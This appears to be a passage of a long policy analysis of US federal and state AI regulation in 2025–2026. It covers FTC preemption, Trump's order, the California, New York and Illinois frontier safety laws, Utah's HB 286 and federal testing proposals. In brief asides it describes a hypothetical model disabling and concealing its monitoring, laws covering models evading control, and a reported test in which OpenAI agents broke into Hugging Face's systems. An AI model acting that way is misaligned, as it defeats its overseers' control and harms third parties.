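A weak standard that worked as a ceiling would override the stricter state frontier safety laws. Federal regulations can override state law as statutes do, so the FCC could in principle set such a standard without Congress. But an agency can regulate only what Congress has authorized it to regulate, and the FCC's statutes cover communication by wire, radio, satellite and cable. The FCC would have to persuade a court that they also cover AI developers' mandatory disclosures about the dangers of their models, which few people would call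 communication in that sense.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a better starting point, because Congress has given it broad power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Section 7 directed its chairman to issue a policy statement explaining when this power preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful outputs. The statement was due in March, but the commission voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to publish a draft for comment.

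Under the FTC's draft, companies that "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with state laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers and thereby violating federal law, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The commission concludes that federal law impliedly preempts such state laws to the extent that they conflict with it.

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool as an accurate judge of applicants, then adjusts its rankings to satisfy a state's rule against discrimination. On the FTC's view, the company has misled its customers. It can avoid this by telling them about the adjustment, because, as PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* explains, the offence is steering the answers secretly. The company can obey both laws by adding a sentence to its contract, so complying with both is not impossible. The commission could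 still argue that the state law obstructs a federal purpose, but its statute aims to prevent deception and has no stated purpose of protecting AI outputs from state regulation.

PYMNTS also notes that AI systems already give different answers to the same question and that the commission has no test for distinguishing deliberate distortion from an honest mistake. Mint's *'Everyone should be deeply suspicious'* (2026) adds that the draft singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

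Privacy and civil liberties groups criticised the draft during the comment period, which closed on 31 July. EPIC wrote that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the draft and warned against making the government the "arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). By September the commission had given no date for a final version. Even a final statement would only describe how the commission reads its own statute, and a court could read it differently.

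### The legislative proposal and its exemptions

Section 8 of the order required Sacks and the president's science adviser to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The Constitution lets a president recommend any law to Congress, but Congress does not have to act on the recommendation. The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026.

This clause contains the order's only exemptions. The proposed law was not to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The clause also allowed exemptions for unspecified "other topics".

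The exemptions apply only to the bill that Sacks was to draft, not to the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the conditions on grants. The department could therefore list a state's 2026 chatbot law for children as onerous, even though the White House was promising to protect such laws in a future statute.

The opening section also promises that a national framework would protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities. These goals closely match Mike Davis's "four Cs", but the exemptions cover much less.

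| Concern | Promised in the order's opening section | Exempt from the proposed preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Yes | Yes |
| Conservatives | Yes, as preventing censorship | No |
| Communities | Yes | Partly, for data centres |
| Creators | Yes, as respecting copyrights | No |
| States' rights | No | Only for the state's own use of AI |
| Catastrophic risk | No | No |

Conservatives worried about political bias did gain something from the FTC's draft, which threatens companies that promise neutrality but secretly steer their chatbots towards one side. Performers gained the least, because Trump did not exempt state likeness laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The order does not mention catastrophic risk.

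### Why pressure worked less well on a president

In July the alliance had a text to criticise, a scheduled vote and a handful of senators who could change the result. In December President Trump could act without a vote in Congress, and the Constitution barred him from running again.

Bannon also has little leverage over Trump. Republican senators listen to *War Room* partly because its audience might support a rival in the next primary, whereas that same audience follows Trump. Bannon dismissed the order as toothless and unenforceable, but he blamed the technology investors around the president for it rather than Trump himself.

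Once Trump had signed the order, opponents had to challenge it in court, where calls from podcast listeners could not help them. A state usually has to show that a federal action has harmed it before it can sue. Its attorney general also decides whether to defend its law, and may prefer to settle, as Weiser did over enforcement. The campaign groups had recruited attorneys general as signatories in 2025, but now needed them to litigate. The November 2026 elections may help, because Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

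The president could not suspend state AI laws all at once, as the moratorium would have done. A year after the order, its clearest result was a pause on enforcement in one state, which had been trying to rewrite its law since 2024. The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026) reported in June, citing the Future of Privacy Forum, that states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The White House also wrote to oppose an AI bill in Utah, a more direct way to influence Republican legislators than a federal lawsuit. The next president can revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

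### DeSantis, the attorneys general and the child-safety exemption

After the executive order, the best-known Republicans in the alliance stayed in it, contrary to the LessWrong commenter's prediction that Trump's supporters would follow him out. DeSantis went furthest. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing the company of knowingly releasing an unsafe product that encourages self-harm and violence, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails.

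Uthmeier's request is closer to what the safety groups want than to a typical child-safety rule, although Florida justifies its campaign mainly as child protection. Trump's exemption would cover some of Florida's laws for minors but not a demand that a company change how it trains its models. A governor who has begun to make such demands has little reason to accept the exemption as a settlement.

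The exemption had not satisfied the attorneys general by the autumn of 2026 either. In late September a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress for mandatory safety testing, incident reporting and international coordination to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence, and for a ban on preempting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Forty had signed the letter against the moratorium in May 2025. The drop may be partly due to Republicans who were satisfied with Trump's promises, but the later letter also asked for much more, and an attorney general could support state power without wanting to regulate superintelligence.

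The order gave child-safety campaigners no immediate reason to break with the safety groups, because it did not protect child-safety laws from the agencies it directed to act against state AI laws. But it did show them what the White House was willing to trade. Byron Donalds, whom Trump endorsed for governor of Florida, praised AI as a source of growth while calling for protections for children. Republicans who shared his view could support a national law that overrode the states on everything except child safety.

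## State AI safety laws after the moratorium failed

No state had a law on catastrophic risk from AI when the Senate struck the moratorium in July 2025. A year later, California, New York and Illinois each had one. These laws are the most direct benefit AI safety groups got from keeping the states free to legislate. But all three states have Democratic governors, and no Republican-led state had passed such a law by July 2026. The best-known attempt, in Utah, failed after the White House sent the legislature a one-sentence memo.

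### Three frontier safety laws

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US frontier AI safety law. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that, while Congress was debating the moratorium, the state senate passed an early version 37 to 0 in May and an assembly committee approved it 12 to 0 on 1 July, the day of the moratorium vote in Washington. Legislators amended the bill several times that summer and passed the final text in September, 59 to 7 in the assembly and 29 to 8 in the senate.

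Encode sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes state AI safety laws. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, and negotiated an amendment that lawmakers took up in January, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

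The three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before have the heaviest duties. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. All three laws therefore cover loss of control, which the safety groups had left out of their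 June 2025 letter to senators.

The table compares the laws, using New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The last two rows show how the moratorium's House text and the later Blackburn–Cruz compromise would have applied to each law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
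|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Safety framework that the developer must publish and follow | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Public report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
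| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Blocked by the House ban? | Yes, until 2035 | Yes, until 2035 | Yes, until 2035 |
| Blocked by the compromise? | Only if the state took the new broadband money | Only if the state took the new broadband money | Only if the state took the new broadband money |

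The House ban's exemption for criminal provisions would not have protected these laws, because all three rely on civil penalties. California's SB 53 also includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The answer for the compromise assumes Senator Cruz was right that his text let a state refuse the new money and keep its laws. On that reading, the safety groups gained far more in these states from stopping the House ban than from stopping the compromise. If Senator Cantwell was right that every state's broadband grant was at risk, the campaign achieved much more in its last 48 hours than Cruz's reading implies.

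### How much the laws require

A developer might discover that a model it uses internally has been switching off the software that monitors it and concealing this. If the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk, it counts as a critical safety incident, and the developer would have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services and 72 hours to tell the authorities in New York and Illinois. The developer would not have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

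The public would probably not hear of the incident, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials will instead publish anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Large developers must also send the states regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

Under these laws, each developer writes its own safety framework and chooses its own risk thresholds, so a careless company can comply while committing to less than a cautious one. The laws set no maximum level of risk and don't let a state block a model's release. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 makes publication mandatory, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and penalizes companies that break their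 own frameworks.

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of revenue for any company that owes the main duties. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final bill. The analysis lists other concessions: legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, and made the assessments of internal use confidential. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the act's penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to the figures in the table. The safety groups had preserved the states' power to legislate, but they still had to bargain with industry in state capitals.

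Illinois went furthest by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year and give it access to unredacted material. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and examines its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A model could still be dangerous if its developer follows an inadequate framework, but an auditor with access to internal documents is much more likely to catch a broken promise than a state official reading the company's website.

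Illinois Republicans helped pass this law. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to AnIntent (2026), a website that credits the figures to NBC News. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* classifies the bill as "broadly bipartisan". Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) presents it to voters as a set of rules for "some of the nation's leading artificial intelligence companies". Democrats control the state, so the Republican minority could not have stopped the bill and risked little by backing it.

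Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to act as a national standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. That weakens the complaint that state laws create a patchwork, at least for frontier safety. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will have met most of the requirements in any of the three states. The similarity also supports the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's June 2025 argument that a few states can set rules for the whole country. People in Utah can read the frameworks that California requires companies to publish, although Utah's legislators did not vote for that requirement, but Utah's officials have no right to the confidential incident reports.

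### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales for Google and the software company Workday, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He drafted it with "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups", according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. The bill was an unusually clear test of the alliance because it covered both catastrophic risk and children's safety, while the frontier laws in the three Democratic states deal only with catastrophic risk.

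Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) sets out the terms. The bill covered developers that train models above 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties applied to those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to:

- publish a public safety plan;
- publish a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach;
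- tell Utah's AI policy office about any safety incident within 15 days.

The bill would also have let whistleblowers sue. PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million. Apart from the child protection plan, the bill is close to SB 53.

Early on, a House committee approved the bill unanimously, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation, endorsed it. Fiefia claimed in his announcement that 90 percent of Utah voters supported it. But some of Utah's leading AI policy experts already feared that Fiefia's proposals would stifle progress and bring the state into conflict with the Trump administration, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children* (2026).

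On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state senate. The White House's one-sentence letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), declares the administration "categorically opposed" to the bill and calls it "unfixable", without giving a legal argument or identifying an offending clause. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article defending the bill, reports that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times and told him that no change would make the bill acceptable.

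The House then held the bill on its floor without a vote, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. The bill most likely never left the House. BillTrack50 lists its last action, on 6 March, as a transfer to the House's file of bills that did not pass, and Fiefia has since spoken of withdrawing it, though Broadband Breakfast reports that it died in the state senate. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

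PPC Land calls the Utah memo the first known case of the White House intervening directly with a Republican-led legislature to suppress AI regulation. It came ten weeks before the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's AI Act, the law that Trump's order had singled out. Unlike a lawsuit, the memo required no legal theory or months in court, because it worked on legislators who did not want to defy a president of their own party. Republican senators had felt the same pressure in July 2025, but Trump had stayed silent in public then.

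### The child-safety promise

Supporters of HB 286 accused the White House of breaking its word. The December order listed child safety among the subjects that a future federal law should leave to the states, but the law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration had still opposed a bill framed around child safety. A conservative opinion article in Deseret News (2026) argued that the White House had offered the exemption as a compromise to Trump voters and then "abruptly reneged". In *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill*, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the memo showed that the talk of protecting children was worth little. The headline did not mention catastrophic risk.

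Strictly speaking, the White House had promised less than its critics claimed. The exemption covered only that future law, and HB 286 covered frontier AI as well as child safety. Its frontier provisions resembled those of California, whose approach the administration disliked.

Utah's other AI bills suggest that these provisions were the obstacle. Fiefia's second proposal, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), known as HB 438, required companies that offer companion chatbots to adopt safety protocols, have outsiders evaluate them and report publicly on the results. Some of these requirements were stricter than those of HB 286, but they concerned chatbot users, not weapons or loss of control. News From The States reported that HB 438 and two bills against non-consensual deepfakes were still advancing swiftly when HB 286 stalled. Both of Fiefia's bills asked AI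 companies for transparency, but only HB 286, his frontier bill, had drawn a White House memo.

The child protection plan in HB 286 did not shield the rest of the bill, if safety groups had hoped it would. The plan may have helped win the unanimous committee vote, and it gave child-safety campaigners such as McKay a reason to regret the bill's failure. But the White House could oppose all of HB 286 without opposing a separate children's bill, which Utah's legislators could still present to parents as an achievement.

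### The Republican legislators who objected

On 3 March more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump and asked him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited the exemptions in his own order. One signatory, Thad Claggett of Ohio, was sponsoring a bill to deny AI any form of legal personhood, which would appeal to conservatives with religious objections to AI. The letter shows that some Republican state legislators still resisted preemption after Trump had taken a public position. HB 286 was nonetheless in the file of failed bills three days later.

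The White House rebuked Fiefia over his bill in February, but on 23 June he won a Republican primary for the state senate, beating the sitting senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. One primary in one district cannot show what Utah Republicans think about frontier AI, and voters may have known Fiefia better for his 2025 law letting people move their social media data between services. Still, other Republicans considering such a bill now have an example of a sponsor who won despite White House opposition.

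He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, and Keith reports that Utah legislators are considering whether to add mandatory audits. They worry about the conflict of interest when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois partly addresses this by forbidding payment that depends on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses the auditor.

Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the frontier safety legislation HB 286, but he is a less certain ally on catastrophic risk than that suggests. At the December 2026 debate in Washington, he argued that states should keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, but that the federal government should, in principle, handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He objected to a proposed federal bill's three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

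### Florida, Nebraska, Tennessee and Texas

Governor DeSantis of Florida, one of the best-known Republicans in the alliance, could not get a vote on his AI bill of rights in the state house, which his own party controls. The state senate passed the bill in early March 2026, but the Republican speaker of the house, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it up and said that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios. DeSantis turned to the courts that summer.

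Nebraska and Tennessee produced bills closer to Utah's. On 15 January, a Nebraska Republican introduced the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required companies that run AI chatbots to write safety plans, set up a formal system for reducing risk and publish the material. Two Tennessee Republicans proposed requiring companies to publish detailed safety plans. The Trump administration also tried to rein in these efforts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Tennessee's bill was still before the legislature in late April. By July, neither state had joined California and New York in placing comprehensive obligations on frontier developers. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine counted Illinois as the third state to do so.

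The Texas legislature had no regular session in 2026, so a frontier bill there would have to wait until 2027.

Republican legislatures have been more willing to protect children than to regulate catastrophic risk. Texas and Utah passed laws on AI and children or vulnerable users before the Senate vote, and Utah's new chatbot bill advanced while HB 286 stalled. Florida is the exception, because its speaker blocked a bill that a popular Republican governor had championed. No Republican-led state had enacted a frontier safety law by the time Illinois did.

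### The charge of left-wing influence

Using public records, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, reported on 22 April 2026 that two groups with "staffing and financial ties to the Left", Encode and the Secure AI Project, had registered lobbyists in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee before Republicans introduced the bills there. In Nebraska the groups hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March. Encode gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced HB 286.

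The groups also appealed to voters. Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for the bill, then cited it in mass text messages urging people to press their representatives. In Tennessee the two groups ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relied on another commissioned poll. Like the polls the alliance cited in 2025, these are open to doubt because a poll's sponsor chooses the questions.

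The Examiner cites the groups' funding and staff as evidence of their politics. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that the group's main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and recent tax filings show continuing grants from liberal donors. Revanur had interned for a Democratic congresswoman. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor. The project does not disclose its own donors.

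Both groups replied that they work with both parties. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, described Encode as a nonpartisan nonprofit that works with policymakers at every level of government. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support Republican and Democratic legislators, and that so many elected officials probably approached it for help because the public supports guardrails. In their replies, neither group disputed the lobbying or the donation.

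There is good evidence that the groups influenced the bills. The Examiner called the Utah and Nebraska bills strikingly similar, and the resemblance extends beyond Republican states. In Illinois, Daniel Didech, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which also required a "public safety and child protection plan". Both groups had sponsored SB 53 in California. Legislators in several states were evidently working from shared ideas, and probably from shared drafts. The records do not show whether the groups persuaded reluctant Republicans or helped willing ones, because a lobbyist would register before the bill's introduction in either case.

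The accusation relies on the word "left" more than the records justify. The bills deal with safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers, and contain nothing like the rules on algorithmic discrimination that the Justice Department attacked in Colorado. The article acknowledges that Encode has also promoted Senator Blackburn. The Examiner did not compare the groups' spending with that of the technology companies on the other side, but it noted that Trump has generous support from technology interests. Seven weeks earlier, it had published an opinion article, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), which praised HB 286 as a measured bill that would create no new regulator.

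The charge can still do damage. A Republican legislator who has just received a hostile memo from the White House does not want to explain why his bill's supporters take money from Democratic donors. Opponents can easily find the safety groups' funders and staff in tax filings and on LinkedIn, so they can repeat the charge in every Republican state where the groups lobby.

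## Whether the alliance could win federal safety testing

Until 2026 the alliance worked mainly to stop Congress and the president from overriding state AI laws. That spring some of its members began asking for federal rules. In March, conservative, labour and AI safety organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a general statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. The endorsers included the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, a group that wants developers to stop work on more powerful models. In May, more than 60 of President Trump's allies asked the government to test the most powerful models and approve them before release. By December 2026 Trump had agreed only to voluntary schemes, and Congress had passed no testing law.

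### The Humans First letter

Humans First, a conservative group, organised the May letter. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party protests against President Obama. Steve Bannon signed the letter, as did Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, the signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems. They argued that such systems can now, or soon will, help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets.

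The signatories compared AI with nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and with aviation systems, which must pass rigorous certification, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner until a regulator has certified the design, and under their proposal AI developers would also have to wait for permission.

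In June 2025 the safety groups left catastrophic risk out of their letter to senators about the moratorium. Eleven months later, Bannon signed a letter that was mostly about catastrophic risk. His signature is the best evidence that some populists had adopted the safety groups' main concern and were no longer just opposing the same bills.

The letter has less political weight than its number of signatories suggests. Around three dozen were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, so the list is better evidence of religious support for regulation than of support among Republican politicians. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, who, like Steinhauser, works for an organisation that campaigns on AI safety.

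The signatories asked Trump to impose the rule by executive order, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*. A president can tell agencies to test models that companies volunteer, but a rule barring companies from releasing models without approval would probably need an act of Congress, for the same reason that Trump could not repeal state AI laws by order. The White House was not inclined to try, and Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

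### Who created and paid for Humans First

Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that researches the dangers of advanced AI, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, and CAIS lent it startup money. Joe Allen of *War Room* had been discussing the idea with CAIS's leaders since summer 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. They presented the group as nonpartisan, with one coalition for the left and another for the right. When CAIS asked people in AI safety who could lead conservatives, Steinhauser recommended Kremer.

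Kremer had obtained the permit for the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. Few people could accuse her of disloyalty to Trump. In April, a month after the public launch, Humans First became a purely conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and the right "operate in completely different ways". Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

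The group's known funding can be traced indirectly to Dustin Moskovitz, the Democratic donor behind Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Kremer told the Examiner that Humans First had taken nothing from Moskovitz, that he had not given to CAIS for several years, and that the group had separated from CAIS before she joined. But by August Humans First still had not repaid the CAIS loan, and Kremer would not tell Transformer how large it was. Transformer could not establish whether the group had other funders. The newsletter disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

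Critics call the group "astroturf", a campaign that poses as grassroots to hide its sponsors. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel argued that it was a "censorship vehicle" built by effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good. Transformer counts Schachtel among the opponents of AI regulation, but he is right about the group's origins. AI safety professionals founded it, and he reported that its website did not mention them.

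Schachtel's claim about censorship is much weaker. The letter to Trump concerned weapons, hacking and financial systems, and only its mention of election integrity comes close to political speech. Schachtel also acknowledges that Bannon's distrust of AI might be genuine. Humans First's early positions did not favour Anthropic, the AI company with the closest links to effective altruism and one in which Moskovitz is an investor. At a meeting in March, the group promoted a pledge for politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic, according to Spitfire News.

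The charge did damage anyway. By August conservative outlets were disavowing Humans First, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). Safety groups needed a conservative organisation that Republicans would trust, but their part in creating Humans First gave opponents a reason to distrust it.

### The order Trump declined to sign

Trump's officials had been negotiating an order on AI testing for weeks before the letter became public. The immediate cause was Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were reportedly pressing for guardrails, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI*. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and suggested licensing AI models as the government licenses drugs. Wiles rebuked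 him on social media.

The draft order was much milder than the letter. It would have let developers volunteer their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony while executives were travelling to it, saying he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China.

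Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the reversal to David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who all phoned the president. Sacks had left his White House post in March and had reportedly told officials that week that he would not oppose the scheme. He then warned Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

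That was a reasonable prediction. Once agencies have staff, procedures and a record of past tests, Congress can make voluntary testing mandatory. This possibility gave safety groups a reason to want a voluntary scheme, and it was why Sacks opposed one.

The president alone made the decision, as he had with the executive order of December 2025, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could phone him directly. Public opinion did not help the alliance much. The day after the postponement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters in which 79 percent favoured government testing of models before release and 87 percent favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute had an interest in the result, though the figure for testing matches Gallup's 2025 finding on AI safety rules.

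### From the June order to the White House accord

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026, in *Tech Policy Press*) describes the May draft as nearly identical, while *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, describes the signed version as scaled back. Both descriptions fit, because Trump kept the voluntary scheme but cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. He also added a direct answer to Sacks, in a sentence that a later president could delete. According to UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

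Much of the federal testing scheme already existed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces that testing to the Biden administration. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) reports that agencies had until 1 August to design the order's new framework.

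In July, before that deadline, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wanted an investigation with independent auditors. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), dated 30 July, called the breach a clear warning and complained that the government had yet to release a clear process for evaluating the dangers of advanced AI.

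In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and rigorous testing, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Trump rejected international control of AI in his speech to the United Nations that month. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord instead. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

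The auditor resembles the one that Illinois will require from 2028, except that Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire one. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control" and ordered work on a way to report incidents, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The administration had thus made loss of control an official subject of study eight months after calling Utah's frontier safety bill "unfixable".

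| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Compulsory? | Could the government stop a release? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans First letter, May 2026 | The government | Yes | Yes | Trump did not adopt it |
| Draft order, May 2026 | National security agencies, up to 90 days before release | No | No | Trump declined to sign it |
| Signed order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before release | No | No | Signed |
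| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies and an outside auditor | No | No | Signed, but unenforceable |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The Department of Energy | Yes | Only if the developer did not take part | Not enacted |

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Republican bill closest to the safety groups' aims came a year before the accord. On 29 September 2025 Senator Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would direct the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California's SB 53 uses.

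Developers would have to take part and give the department the information it needed. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, much harsher than SB 53's fines. The bill would not require the approval that Bannon later asked for, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The department would report to Congress on what permanent oversight should look like.

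Congress had not passed Hawley and Blumenthal's bill by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the two senators would then have to reintroduce it. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Joe Allen's prediction that their work together could grow into a larger coalition, perhaps uniting Bernie Sanders with Marsha Blackburn or Ron DeSantis.

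Hawley's other AI bills addressed different concerns. One would ban trade in AI technology with China, and another, which he was circulating in early 2026, would keep data centres' electricity costs off household bills, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Blackburn's bill for a single federal rulebook, like the bills by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, raised the question of preemption again.

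### Where populists want something different

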